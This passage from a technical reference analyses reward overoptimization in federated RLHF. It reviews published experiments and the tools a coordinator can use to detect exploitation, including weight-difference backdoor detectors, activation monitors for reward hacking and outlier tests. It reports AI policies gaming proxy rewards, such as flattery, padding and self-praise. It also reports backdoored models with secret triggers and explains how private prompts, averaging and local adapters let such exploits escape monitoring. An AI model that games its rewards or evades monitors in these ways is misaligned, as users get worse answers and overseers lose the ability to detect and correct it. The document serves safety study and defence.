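Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in each direction. For two successive changes δ₁ and δ₂, the total divergence is the sum of their separate divergences plus a cross term, δ₁ᵀFδ₂. If the directions are independent, the cross terms tend to cancel and the divergences add. If the two changes are identical, the total change is twice as large as either one, and its divergence is four times as large.

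Twenty rounds of 0.05 nats therefore give a total divergence of about 1 nat if their directions are independent. If the directions are all the same, the total is 20² × 0.05, or about 20 nats. Even a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of rounds nearly triples the independent total, to about 2.9 nats. The approximation holds only for small changes, so the figure of 20 nats is rough.

The effect on a single trait can be calculated exactly. Suppose, as before, that one in ten of the assistant's original replies is long-winded, and that the protocol lets the policy move up to 0.05 nats from its reference policy. If the original model remains the reference, the share of long-winded replies can never exceed about 21%. If each round uses the latest model as its reference, the share can rise from 10% to 21% in the first round, 34% in the second and 50% in the third. By the eighth round every reply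 can be long-winded, which puts the policy 2.3 nats from the original model even though no round exceeded the 0.05-nat limit.

Shared flaws are the ones most likely to push in the same direction every round. If the coordinator picks 100 new phones each round, their client-specific flaws differ from those of the previous 100 and partly cancel, while the shared flaw accumulates. In the example with variances of 0.2 and 0.8, the shared part of the averaged error has 25 times the variance of the client-specific part after one round. After 20 rounds, the ratio for the accumulated error is 500. Preferences that most owners really hold also push in a consistent direction, so steady drift alone is not a sign of exploitation.

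The same approximation applies across clients within a round. If the policies on 100 phones each move 5 nats in independent directions, their average moves only about 0.05 nats. The shared model can therefore move very little even when the policies on individual phones change a lot.

Keeping the original model as the reference prevents the build-up from repeated tilting, because every round has the same optimum if the rewards don't change. But it does not guarantee that a rare flaw stays diluted, because the pooling formula assumes all clients train on the same prompts. If a prompt occurs on only one phone, no other client's reward or KL penalty applies to it.

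Suppose that phone has a weight of 1% and reaches its own optimum on the prompt every round, while the other phones' updates don't change the shared policy's answer to that prompt. The shared policy closes 1% of the remaining gap each round, so it gets halfway to the full exploit in 69 rounds and 90% of the way in about 229. Real networks generalize between prompts, so training on similar questions on other phones might slow the change or speed it up. But a cue that occurs on only one phone, such as the notes in an assistant's memory, could keep the other phones' training from affecting the exploit. Williams and colleagues' chatbot used such cues to treat 2% of its simulated users differently.

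*EMA Policy Gradient* describes using a moving average of past weights as an intermediate choice of reference policy. *EMAgnet* cites work in which this improved performance and stability in RLHF and other reinforcement learning. A moving average constrains the policy more than the latest model does. But if the policy drifts steadily in one direction, the average follows at a roughly constant distance, so it limits the speed of the drift but not the total distance.

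Wolf and colleagues observed a build-up of this kind in central training. When they started each run from the previous run's policy, divergence from the original model compounded over the four runs. The policy overoptimized again in the second run and did not recover. Its mean gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth runs, even though each used a reward model trained on fresh labels. Policies that restarted from the original model each time kept improving. Starting from weights between the previous run's initial and final ones gave better results on average but did not rescue the most badly overoptimized policies.

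Each federated round also starts from the latest shared model, so FedAvg resembles the version that failed to recover. But Wolf and colleagues' runs were on a very different scale, with 6,000 training steps each and a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001), and some policies moved more than 200 nats. They attribute the failure partly to the policy's replies becoming too uniform for further training to improve. A few local steps on a phone would do much less damage per round, and updates from other phones might keep the replies more varied. However, the fresh labels in this experiment did not repair the policy, even though they came from the gold model itself and were better than any a phone's owner could provide.

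## What published federated experiments measured

Most predictions about averaging come from formulas and experiments on centrally trained models. Federated RLHF experiments could test them, but only if the researchers judged success by something other than the training reward, which keeps rising even when a policy is overoptimized.

### Film reviews scored by the training reward

In the language experiment with FedRLHF, Fan and colleagues simulated five film-review platforms, each with about 10,000 reviews from the IMDb website. Each platform trained GPT-2 to write reviews with a positive tone. In place of human feedback, every client ran the same sentiment classifier, a DistilBERT model already fine-tuned on IMDb reviews. The reward for client k was

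R_k = λ_k · sentiment + (1 − λ_k) · fluency

The fluency score came from the log-probability a language model assigned to the text. The five clients had λ_k values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

The average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 over five rounds, with a single random seed. The test prompts came from the 20% of reviews held back from training, but the scores came from the same classifier and fluency formula as in training. Held-out prompts show whether the policy's learned behavior generalizes to new prompts. If the policy had learned that a string of superlatives raises the classifier's score, it would also produce superlatives on the held-out prompts and score just as well.

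The average reward could also hide a loss of fluency. The five values of λ_k average 0.5, so if sentiment and fluency changed equally on every client, the average reward would change by half of their combined change. A rise of 0.16 could mean that sentiment rose by 0.32 and fluency stayed level, or that sentiment rose by 0.42 and fluency fell by 0.10. Something like the second case happened on the client with λ_k = 0.9, where sentiment improved more than on any other client and fluency noticeably declined. With those weights, a policy can lose eight points of fluency for one point of sentiment and still increase its reward. This isn't in itself overoptimization, because the reward was explicitly defined to favor that trade, but the experiment had no users who could judge whether the trade was a good one.

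After about 1,500 training samples, the federated policy received more reward than a centrally trained one. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the clients' data and the regular averaging, which they think reduced overfitting. The federated policy could also have received more reward because it exploited the classifier more thoroughly. Scores from human readers, or from a second classifier trained on different reviews, could have distinguished between the two explanations.

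The set-up also leaves out the main weakness of the phone in the running example, because no client had to fit a reward model to a few comparisons of its own. All five clients used the same classifier, so they shared any flaw in it, and averaging could not have diluted that flaw.

### Film ratings from real people

The other FedRLHF experiment does have an independent measure. Fan and colleagues took ten users from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and trained a model to predict whether each user would give a film at least four stars. A program simulated feedback by adding random noise to the user's real rating. It returned −1 if the model's prediction was more than half a star too high, 1 if more than half a star too low, and 0 otherwise. The program also compared pairs of films. Each client fitted a local reward model to this feedback and trained its predictor by Q-learning,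 a method that estimates how much reward each action will bring.

Accuracy against the real ratings rose from 62.9% to 77.7% over five rounds, averaged over five runs. In the last round, the rank correlation between predicted and real preferences ranged from 0.06 for the worst-served client to 0.61 for the best-served. A correlation of 0 would mean that the predicted ranking of films was unrelated to the user's actual preferences.

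A model can have high accuracy and a low correlation. If a user gives three quarters of films four stars or more, a model that always predicts a high rating is right 75% of the time, but it is useless for choosing between two films.

The published accuracies also appear inconsistent. Fan and colleagues describe the global figure as a weighted average of the clients' accuracies, but it is higher than the 75.3% they report as the best client's final accuracy, and an average can't exceed its highest member. One of the figures must be wrong or measure something else. The improvement may well be real, but its exact size is doubtful.

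When the experiment was repeated with 50 clients, the average accuracy rose again and the spread between clients widened. The paper presents the wider spread as a sign of personalization, but it could equally mean that some users gained much less than others, which a coordinator watching only the average would miss.

This experiment was unlikely to produce overoptimization. The simulated feedback was the user's real rating plus random noise, with no systematic error such as a preference for flattery. The policy also only predicted ratings for existing films, so it could not invent something new that the reward model overrated, like the 400-word reply.

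### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Fan and colleagues also prove that FedRLHF converges. With N clients and T rounds, and with a suitable step size, their result is

E[J(θ*) − J(θ_avg)] ≤ (L/(μT)) · (J(θ*) − J(θ₀)) + (G² + σ²)/(2μN) + (L/μ) · λH_max

J is the expected shaped reward, averaged over clients. θ₀ is the starting weights, θ_avg is the average of the shared weights over all rounds, and θ* is the weights that maximize J. G limits the size of the gradients, σ² limits their noise, and L limits how abruptly they can change. μ describes how steeply J must slope wherever it is below its maximum. The first term shrinks with more rounds and the second with more clients.

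Every J in this formula is a proxy reward. The theorem limits how far the policy's proxy score can fall below the best possible one, and it doesn't include the users' true preferences. If flattery earns the highest score, a small gap means the policy flatters nearly as much as the reward allows. Anna's and Beth's phones have the same proxy, so the theorem gives the same bound for both.

The third term contains the limit on human feedback, H_max, and the feedback's weight, λ. It does not shrink with longer training or more phones. Since L can't be smaller than μ, the term is always at least λH_max, so the guarantee is tightest when users' feedback counts least. The term is an allowance for error in J and does not cap the policy's divergence from the original model, although Fan and colleagues say it keeps the influence of feedback controlled and prevents excessive deviations.

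The proof also assumes that the gradient of J is zero only where J reaches its maximum. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption for reinforcement learning.

A further theorem concerns personalization, defined as the KL divergence of a client's policy from the shared policy. By that definition, a policy that diverges far from the shared one because it has learned to flatter its user is highly personalized. The theorem describes a tradeoff between personalization and "global performance", which includes only the intrinsic reward, not the feedback. Neither quantity measures whether the user is happier with a personalized policy.

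### Selectors and an outside judge

Wu and colleagues trained their policies on choices made by FedBis and FedBiscuit selectors, then had GPT-4 and Auto-J, a model built for evaluating text, judge the results. This was a better measure because neither judge had supplied the training signal.

Each client trains its selector on every comparison twice, reversing the order of the two responses the second time, so that the selector can't learn to favour a response for its position. Training an ordinary reward model on a comparison requires holding the intermediate calculations for both responses in memory at once, which a selector avoids.

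FedBiscuit trains several selectors, always an odd number. It starts with a warm-up in which clients from the whole federation train each selector.

1. Every client measures how well each selector predicts its own comparisons and reports the losses to the server.
2. The server assigns each client to the selector that suits it best. If too many clients want the same one, it moves the surplus to their next choices, until the groups differ in size by at most one client.
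3. Each group trains its selector by federated averaging. The server regroups the clients every 50 or 100 rounds, depending on the task.
4. When training is over, the selectors vote on each pair of responses that the language model has written, and the majority choice becomes the preferred response for DPO.

The idea behind the vote is that a policy would struggle to fool several selectors at once without really improving.

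For the summarization task, the clients were 53 paid labellers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. Together they made 92,858 comparisons, an average of about 1,750 each, although one labeller made 12,985 and another made only one. The table shows how often a judge preferred summaries written by Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, to reference summaries of the same posts. The selectors in these runs were Qwen-2 models with 0.5 billion parameters.

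| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (raw model) | 67.3% |
| Federated fine-tuning with FedAvg | 28.7% |
| FedDPO | 49.0% |
| FedBis, one selector | 86.7% |
| FedBiscuit, three selectors | 78.5% |
| FedBiscuit, five selectors | 74.0% |

The published win counts imply about 6,550 posts, so the random choice of posts accounts for only about half a point in the last three rows. FedBis and FedBiscuit clearly produced summaries that the judge preferred to the raw model's. Wu and colleagues conclude that both methods make the output more professional and readable.

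An outside judge can still share the selector's weaknesses. Yang and colleagues warn that language models used as judges show systematic biases. Wu and colleagues print sample summaries as evidence of quality, including FedBiscuit's summary of a post about a teenager who changed a light bulb for an old man and got a 50p coin. The prompt set a limit of 50 words, but FedBiscuit's summary has 66 and ends with a smile on the old man's face and a moral about old age, neither of which is in the post. The FedAvg model summarized the post accurately in 20 words. Wu and colleagues do not say how the judge scored this example, and one summary proves little. Still, if the judge tends to pick the longer version, a policy could win more often by padding its summaries.

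The sample also suggests that some of the gain in win rate may have come simply from the policy learning to finish its summaries within the length limit. The experimenters cut off every summary at 80 tokens (words or parts of words), and the raw model's summary stops in the middle of a sentence.

More selectors made results worse, the opposite of what the voting argument predicts. The order was the same with selectors of 1.5 billion parameters, where the win rates were about 82%, 80% and 76%. The experiment can't distinguish between two possible causes. Each selector learns from fewer people when there are more selectors, about 18 labellers with three selectors and only about 11 with five. The selectors also share a pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that such ensembles keep many of the flaws their members share.

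The vote did help in a separate set of runs that used a 7-billion-parameter model as both selector and policy. FedBis won 71.4% of comparisons and FedBiscuit won 80.7%, slightly more than the 78.9% for a selector trained centrally on all the data. The two federated methods agreed with human labellers almost equally often, 70.4% and 70.5% of the time, while the central selector agreed 73.1% of the time. In these runs, a selector's accuracy on existing comparisons therefore poorly predicted how well the resulting policy performed.

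These runs also produced the closest published result to an overoptimization peak. Wu and colleagues had selectors from different stages of training pick the best of several summaries, and tracked Auto-J's rating of the chosen ones. The rating rose and later fell with the central selector and with FedBis, but had not fallen after 500 rounds with FedBiscuit. Wu and colleagues call the decline reward hacking, but the selector was getting worse at choosing, probably because it had overfitted its training data. No policy was learning to exploit it during this test.

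The experiments don't cover personal taste either, because no client had tastes of its own that a local policy could match or fail to match. The labellers were doing one job for one research project. In a second task, on answering questions, the "preferences" were the numbers of likes that answers had received on Reddit, and the 200 clients differed mainly in subject matter.

### Why federated DPO fell below the raw model

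Of the methods in these experiments, FedDPO most resembles the phone in the running example. Each client runs DPO on its private comparisons, which changes the language model itself, and the coordinator averages the results. FedDPO cut Gemma-2B's win rate from 67.3% to 49.0%, which resembles the failure that this reference describes but may not be an instance of it.

Wu and colleagues blame a mismatch between the preference data and the model's own outputs. Other models had written the summaries that the labellers compared, so DPO trained Gemma to favour one unfamiliar text over another. This may have had unpredictable effects on the texts Gemma would normally write. FedBis avoids the problem because the language model being trained writes both responses in every pair.

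Overoptimization is a plausible rival explanation. Rafailov and colleagues found that small models deteriorated soonest under DPO, and in the federated experiment the larger LLaMA-2-7B's win rate hardly changed, from 76.8% before FedDPO to 77.0% after. But a larger model might also handle unfamiliar text better, so the difference in size fits both explanations. The FedAvg result favours the mismatch explanation, because ordinary fine-tuning has no preference score to exploit and yet did even more damage.

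Evidence of overoptimization would be a proxy reward that kept rising after the judge's score had started to fall in the same run. For DPO, the proxy could be the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities. Wu and colleagues report only the best saved checkpoint for each method, and their appendices give no results by training epoch. A method that peaked at 80% and then fell to 50% would therefore have the same table entry as one that stayed at 80%. They write that a policy trained for longer against a single selector degrades significantly, but publish no curve to support this.

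FedDPO's best checkpoint was 18 points worse than the raw model, which also counts against overoptimization as the cause of the drop. An overoptimized policy normally improves before it declines, so its best checkpoint should be at least as good as the raw model. FedDPO's policy may never have improved, unless it peaked briefly before the first checkpoint or the researchers chose the checkpoint by some other measure.

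### Later studies

*FIRM* (Nourzad, Roknilamouki and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the design at issue. Each client trains its policy by reinforcement learning against several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and sends only the resulting weights to the server. The client computes a gradient for each reward and looks for the mixture of gradients with the smallest length. A small step along that mixture lowers none of the rewards, which would guard against the kind of trade-off in which the IMDb client lost its fluency. In practice, random variation gave clients very different mixtures, and their updates partly cancelled. *FIRM* therefore adds a penalty for unequal mixtures, which makes the clients more consistent but weakens the guarantee that no reward falls.

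Their experiments include clients with different reward models but measure the outcome by the reward curves. Their convergence proof has the same gap as FedRLHF's. It shows that the policy approaches a point where no small change would raise all the rewards together, but those rewards are all proxies. Optimizing them together would not remove a flaw that the helpfulness and harmlessness models share.

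Clients in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) jointly train one or more reward models and then adapt them to their own data. The researchers measure the models' accuracy after a few local steps, because phones have little computing power, and again after longer training. However, Eisenstein and colleagues found that equally accurate reward models could give very different scores to the replies that optimization selects.

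In *APPA*, a frozen preference predictor reads a few examples from each group's data and then produces that group's rewards. The server sees these rewards and the answers, so it could easily have an outside judge score the same answers and plot both sets of scores together. FGRPO, Fed-GRPO and FedMOA mostly rewarded correct answers, so the proxy reward could not diverge much from the goal.

A brief search in October 2026 found no federated study that tracks a proxy reward and an independent gold reward over the same training run. The search was narrow, so such a study may exist.

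### The missing experiment

Researchers have already run the centralized version of this experiment many times. Wolf and colleagues, for example, used a 410-million-parameter policy. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter gold model on 57,000 comparisons and used it to relabel another 30,000 for training the proxy reward models. Proxy rewards rose under every training method, but most of the standard methods overoptimized. The 30,000 relabeled comparisons would give 600 federated clients 50 each.

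A federated version needs a different gold model for every client. The simplest way to get one is to start from a common gold score g and add personal tastes:

u_k(x, y) = g(x, y) + Σ_j v_kj · f_j(x, y)

Here f_j measures a trait such as length, warmth or bluntness, and v_kj is how much client k likes it. The experimenters would then know each simulated owner's true preference exactly.

Each client's own gold model would label between 50 and 5,000 comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula, and the client would fit a small reward model to them. In half of the runs, the labels should also contain a mistake that all owners make, such as a bonus for flattery that is absent from u_k, to imitate users who are fooled every time. The clients would then train and average their policies as in FedRLHF, continuing well past a sensible stopping point.

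| What to record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Proxy and gold scores of each client's policy after every local step, against KL divergence | Whether local policies pass a peak, and how early with 50 comparisons |
| Scores of the averaged policy under every client's proxy and gold models | Whether averaging removes the exploits or only the client-specific ones |
| Each reward model's errors, on the original model's replies and on the trained policy's | How much of the error is shared, and whether that part grows during training |
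| Guesses about which clients have passed their peak, from the updates alone | Whether the failure is covert in practice |

Raw reward scores are not directly comparable, so the experimenters would have to subtract each prompt's average score and put the proxy and gold scores on the same scale before calculating the errors in the third row.

Three comparison runs are necessary. The first would train a central reward model on all the clients' pooled comparisons, then train a central policy against it. If that policy peaks much later than the federated one, keeping the data apart is part of the problem. If both peak at the same point, a shared flaw or the training method is the likelier cause. The second run would train clients alone, without averaging, to show how much protection averaging provides. The third would use the gold models themselves as rewards, to measure how much satisfaction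 a policy of this size can deliver.

Wolf and colleagues combined results from different random seeds by grouping those with similar KL divergence and plotting the mean and spread of the gold score in each group. The federated experiment could combine seeds the same way, but it should keep the clients' curves separate, because a mean over 100 clients could keep rising while the gold scores of ten collapsed.

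The experiment should need only a moderate amount of computing power. Fan and colleagues simulated all their clients on a single consumer graphics card, although their language model was about a third of the size of the policy that Wolf and colleagues used, and they had only five clients in that task. The main limitation is that a gold model's preferences are fixed, so it can't simulate an owner who grows tired of flattery. A smaller trial with volunteers, who would rate the old and new policies again some weeks later, could check whether the simulated owners behave like real ones.

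## What the coordinator can learn from the model and the updates

Without gold models, a real coordinator can examine only the averaged model and, if there is no secure aggregation, each phone's update. It can use these to detect many changes in behaviour, but they are much less useful for deciding whether a change serves a particular owner, because phones like Anna's and Beth's send the same update.

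### Comparing old and new models on public prompts

The simplest test compares the newest shared model with earlier ones.

1. The coordinator keeps a copy of the original model and of the shared model after every round.
2. It collects a few thousand public prompts that resemble what people ask the assistant, and uses the same set every time.
3. The old and new models answer every prompt with the same settings.
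4. A judge that had no part in the training picks the better of each pair of answers without knowing which model is newer. It sees each pair twice, in opposite orders, in case it favours whichever answer comes first.
5. A program measures known symptoms, such as the length of replies and the share of phrases that repeat. To measure flattery, the coordinator asks some questions twice, once neutrally and once with a wrong opinion attached ("I'm sure it's Sydney"), and counts how often the answer changes to agree.
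6. The coordinator compares the results with those for the previous round and for the original model.

The comparison with the original model matters because small changes in each round can add up, as they did in the earlier example of long-winded replies.

This kind of test can detect small changes. Meta's moderate chatbot said "bye" in 2.0% of its replies, up from 0.72%. If public prompts drew out goodbyes as often as real chats did, about 1,300 replies from each model would give an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level. Searching through 1,000 words, with a correction for running so many tests, would need only about 3,900 replies from each. The coordinator could therefore look for verbal habits that nobody had predicted.

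A language-model judge is less dependable. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against a judge that gave extra reward for a planted quirk. In one run, the model learned to praise its own answers. It scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the quirk. But it scored higher than that model, 10.5 to 8.5, on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark on which a language model compares pairs of answers. The difference may be noise, but a coordinator that relied on this benchmark would have had no warning. Wang and colleagues suggest that some exploits happen to suit the benchmark's judge.

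### Private prompts, unusual tastes and dilution

The coordinator cannot use public prompts to find behaviour that only private prompts trigger, such as the harmful advice that Williams and colleagues' chatbot gave to users whose favourite colour was red.

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim et al., 2025) shows how hard it can be to find a cue that triggers hidden behavior. Models were fine-tuned to bring up a hidden topic, such as basketball, only when a message began with a secret code. An agent built on GPT-5.1 could ask both the original and the altered model up to 20 questions, but it was poor at identifying the topic. It still did badly when allowed 100 questions with one of the models, but did well once it was given the code. This is a harder case than most accidental exploits, because the training explicitly kept the altered models close to the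 originals whenever the code was absent.

Unusual preferences cause a different problem, because the judge applies its own standards. It may mark down a blunt reply that one owner wants and approve a warm one that another owner strongly dislikes.

Averaging makes a single phone's effect almost impossible to detect. With equal weights, each of 1,000 phones contributes 0.1% of the mean. Suppose 10% of the assistant's original replies were long-winded, and one phone trains against the reward model that adds half a point for length, with β = 0.1. If it reaches its optimal policy, about 94% of its replies are long-winded. If the other 999 phones are neutral about length, about 10.05% of the averaged model's replies are long-winded. The coordinator would need around seven million replies from each of the original and averaged models to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

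Without secure aggregation, the coordinator could rebuild this phone's policy from its update and would probably need only ten of the policy's replies to notice the change. Testing the policies of all 1,000 phones on 200 prompts each would take 200,000 replies per round, which is feasible for a small model. The coordinator would then know which phones' policies had started giving long-winded replies to public prompts, but not which owners liked such replies.

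### Reading the weights

The coordinator can also examine the weight changes. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) proposes WeightWatch, a method that needs the original and fine-tuned weights but none of the training data.

A layer of a language model multiplies its input, a list of numbers called activations, by a weight matrix. WeightWatch subtracts the original matrix from the fine-tuned one and uses singular value decomposition to split the difference into directions ranked by strength. It keeps the 20 strongest directions for each of two matrices in every layer. The fine-tuned model then processes ordinary conversations while WeightWatch measures how closely the activations line up with each direction and records the highest and lowest values. If a later conversation produces a value outside that range, WeightWatch flags it and widens the range.

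False alarms become rarer as the range widens. After n − 1 harmless conversations, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1% only after about 256,000 conversations, but the measured rates were low.

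Most of the test models had a backdoor, meaning they had been trained to obey harmful requests when a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. Others had undergone "unlearning", or training to remove particular knowledge or behaviour. For these, flagging a question about the removed material counted as a hit.

| Test models | Hits, after the model had replied | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
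| Backdoor, low-rank fine-tuning (5 trigger types) | 100% for four types, 67% for one | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoor, full fine-tuning (3 trigger types) | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoor, poisoned RLHF data (5 models) | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Harry Potter facts removed | 91% | 1.8% |
| Hazardous biology and cyber knowledge removed | 36% | 0.7% |
| Harmful content removed | 95% | 0.9% |

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 67% to trigger words that were also common in the ordinary chats, and report a much better result with different words. On the five RLHF models, a leading method that looks only at the model's outputs found 0.3% to 32% of the triggers with false alarms limited to 2%.

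Researchers have tried WeightWatch on RLHF updates that an attacker had poisoned with a sharply defined trigger. But none of the models in the table was an average of many clients' updates or had gradually overoptimized a reward.

A second experiment is closer to what a coordinator would need. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models and had GPT-5.1 summarize the ones that gave the most extreme values for each direction. For Qwen, 26 summaries mentioned emoji, compared with two for Llama and one for OLMo. In a follow-up test on 50 prompts, Qwen used emoji in half its replies, a habit the researchers believe nobody had documented before. A coordinator could discover unexpected habits this way. However, the number of summaries that mention a habit is only a rough guide to its strength. OLMo used emoji in 26% of replies with one such summary, while Llama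 used them in 6% with two. The method also detects only behaviour that occurs in the conversations it processes, so it would miss behaviour that appears only on private prompts.

Averaging should shrink changes specific to one client much more than changes that clients share. Suppose each of 1,000 phones changes a large weight matrix with strength 1 along its own direction and strength 0.1 along a direction common to all of them. If the directions are all at right angles, the averaged change has strength 0.001 along each phone's own direction and 0.1 along the common one. The common direction is then 100 times as strong as any other, so WeightWatch would include it in its top 20 but miss nearly all the others. Reading the averaged weights could therefore help to find shared flaws, though it would also pick up widely held preferences.

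Goel and colleagues try to get the altered model to describe its own changes. They make thousands of fine-tuned variants of a model with known alterations, then train a single low-rank adapter on them. With this adapter added, a variant should answer correctly when asked what topic it was trained on. If the adapter has learned a general skill, it should also work on variants it wasn't trained on.

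For the hidden-topic models, the adapter was trained on 4,660 variants and tested on another 100. A language model scored each answer from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical to the real topic). Two 4-billion-parameter models averaged about 4.8 with the adapter, compared with about 1.2 when the altered models were simply asked. In a second test, which was to recover the headline behind a set of invented news stories, the averages were 4.2 and 4.6 with the adapter and 1.0 for asking.

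But an adapter trained on topics scored only 1.1 to 1.3 on headlines, and one trained on headlines did no better on topics. The researchers also trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, and these failed on all 100 test variants for each of five models. Every test variant had something to find, so the scores do not show how often the adapter would raise a false alarm on a harmless update. The variants came from ordinary fine-tuning on examples, not RLHF, and each contained a single alteration rather than an average of many.

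A coordinator could adapt the method by simulating phones with deliberately faulty reward models, one that overvalues length and another that overvalues agreement, and training an adapter to identify the fault. The adapter would probably recognize only the faults it was trained on, since the skill hardly transferred between topics and headlines.

### Monitoring activations

A model's activations may contain signs of reward hacking that are hard to spot in its replies. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao built a monitor to look for these signs as the model writes (*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, 2026).

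They fine-tuned two adapters for each model, one on ordinary instructions and one on a public collection of reward hacks, such as stuffing an answer with keywords that the scoring rule rewards. They passed the activations from each of the last four layers through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then trained simple classifiers on those features to tell the two adapters apart. For a new reply, the monitor averages the classifiers' probabilities over all words and layers, and flags the reply if the average is at least 0.5.

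The test used adapters that the monitor had not seen and that were trained on mixtures of ordinary data and reward hacks. The table compares the monitor's verdicts with GPT-4o's judgements of the replies. The F1 score combines the share of hacks the monitor caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Reward hacks in the training data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
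| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The monitor did worst on Llama when hacks were rare and worst on Qwen when the data contained only hacks. If misses and false alarms were equally common, an F1 of 0.76 would mean the monitor missed about a quarter of the hacks and about a quarter of its alarms were wrong. When the models reasoned step by step, the signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's, while Falcon's pattern depended on the mixture of hacks and other data. A coordinator would therefore have to calibrate a monitor for its own model. Wilhelm and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one collection of reward hacks and a few models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

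They did not test averaged updates. Their closest test of a diluted exploit was the 5% mixture, but 5% is 50 times the share of one client in 1,000, and mixing training data differs from averaging weights. The monitor also has to run while the model answers prompts, so the coordinator could use it only on public prompts.

### Detectors that can read the training outputs

Even an observer who can read everything the policy writes during training may struggle to tell when exploitation began. Wang and colleagues used rubric-based training, in which a language model scores each reply against written criteria. They added 0.5 to the score whenever a reply had a planted feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They recorded the score with and without this bonus, so they could estimate the step at which the policy began to exploit it. The policy learned the exploit in six of eight runs.

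Several detectors then received the prompts and replies from those six runs, but not the clean score. Two simple monitors judged three replies from each of 16 evenly spaced points in training, one point at a time. One monitor could also see the proxy score, but this did not help. Both missed the exploitation in the same three runs. In the other three, the alarms were off by a total of 217 steps for the monitor without the proxy score and 300 for the one with it.

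Detectors that compared replies from different stages of training did better. General coding agents noticed the exploitation in all six runs, but their estimates of when it began varied widely. One agent put the start at step 158 in a run where the reference was step 460. The best detector, an agent that Wang and colleagues designed for the task, also noticed the exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates fell outside the plausible ranges by a total of 11 steps. All six runs contained an exploit, so the comparison does not measure false alarms.

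The specialized agent's success is a good reason for a coordinator to keep its old models, since a gradual change in style is easier to see when early and late replies are side by side. But the agent read replies to the actual training prompts, and in FedRLHF those replies never leave the phones.

The experiments also suggest which exploits would appear first. The policy took fewer than 120 steps to start exploiting features that were about as common in good early replies as in poor ones. It took more than 450 steps to start exploiting self-praise, which was more common in poor replies. A habit that often accompanies good answers, such as writing at length, could therefore develop early, while the assistant is still improving in other ways.

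### Outlier tests and minority preferences

When the coordinator can see individual updates, it can look for outliers, for example by measuring each update's distance from the average and then discarding or shrinking the furthest ones. This is a natural defence against a client that sends a deliberately harmful update. It is much less suitable for detecting overoptimization, because an unusual owner also produces an unusual update.

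Suppose the coordinator could summarize each update as two numbers, the change in length and the change in bluntness. Of 1,000 phones, 940 send updates that are close to zero on both. Another 20 have owners who want blunt answers, and their updates score 3 for bluntness. Another 20 have owners who want long explanations, and their updates score 3 for length. The reward models on the last 20 have wrongly learned to reward padding, and their updates also score 3 for length. A test that flags any update more than 2 units from the average would flag 60 phones, but only 20 of them have an exploit. No change to the threshold would separate those 20 from the phones whose owners want long explanations.

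When most phones share a flaw, the test flags the wrong ones. If 900 of the 1,000 phones learn to flatter, with a score of 3 for flattery, and the rest stay at zero, the average is 2.7. The flattering phones are only 0.3 units from the average and the other 100 are 2.7 units from it, so the test flags the phones that did not learn to flatter.

In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, Jiang and Sarkar (2026) give the example of an intensive-care doctor and a casual user asking about restaurants. They treat such differences as genuine preferences that the coordinator should not average away. Their analysis includes the mean squared distance between each client's gradient (the direction in which its training pushes the weights) and the average gradient. An outlier test uses much the same distance to flag updates as suspicious. Discarding distant updates would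 therefore protect the shared model from some exploits, but the model would also learn less from the owners it already serves worst.

The coordinator could compare each phone only with phones whose owners have similar tastes, perhaps by grouping clients as FedBiscuit does. This would keep updates from large minorities from looking abnormal. But phones with the same exploit would tend to end up in the same group, where their updates would look normal too.

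### Private adapters

Some designs withhold part of the model from the coordinator. In Jiang and Sarkar's method, each phone has a copy of the shared model and its own low-rank adapter. At the start of a round, the phone downloads the shared weights, adds its stored adapter, and runs a few steps of DPO that change both. It uploads only the change in the shared weights, and the adapter never leaves the phone. The owner's assistant uses the two together, so a coordinator that rebuilds a policy from the update gets a different policy from the one the owner talks to.

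The upload can omit exactly the personal part of what the phone has learned. Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the shared model, and the phone's training loss is lowest when the total weight is 1.5. Once the adapter supplies the missing 0.5, training has no reason to change the shared weight, and the phone reports no change. The same holds for whole matrices. The phone's effective weights are W + sBA, where W is a shared matrix, B and A are the adapter's two small matrices and s is a fixed scale. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to these effective weights. The gradients for the adapter are then

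∇_B = s · G · Aᵀ and ∇_A = s · Bᵀ · G

When the adapter has converged, both of its gradients are zero. G, which is also the gradient for the shared matrix W, then has no component in any direction that the adapter covers. If the exploit lies entirely in those directions, the phone's update contains no trace of it, so the tests in this section cannot detect it.

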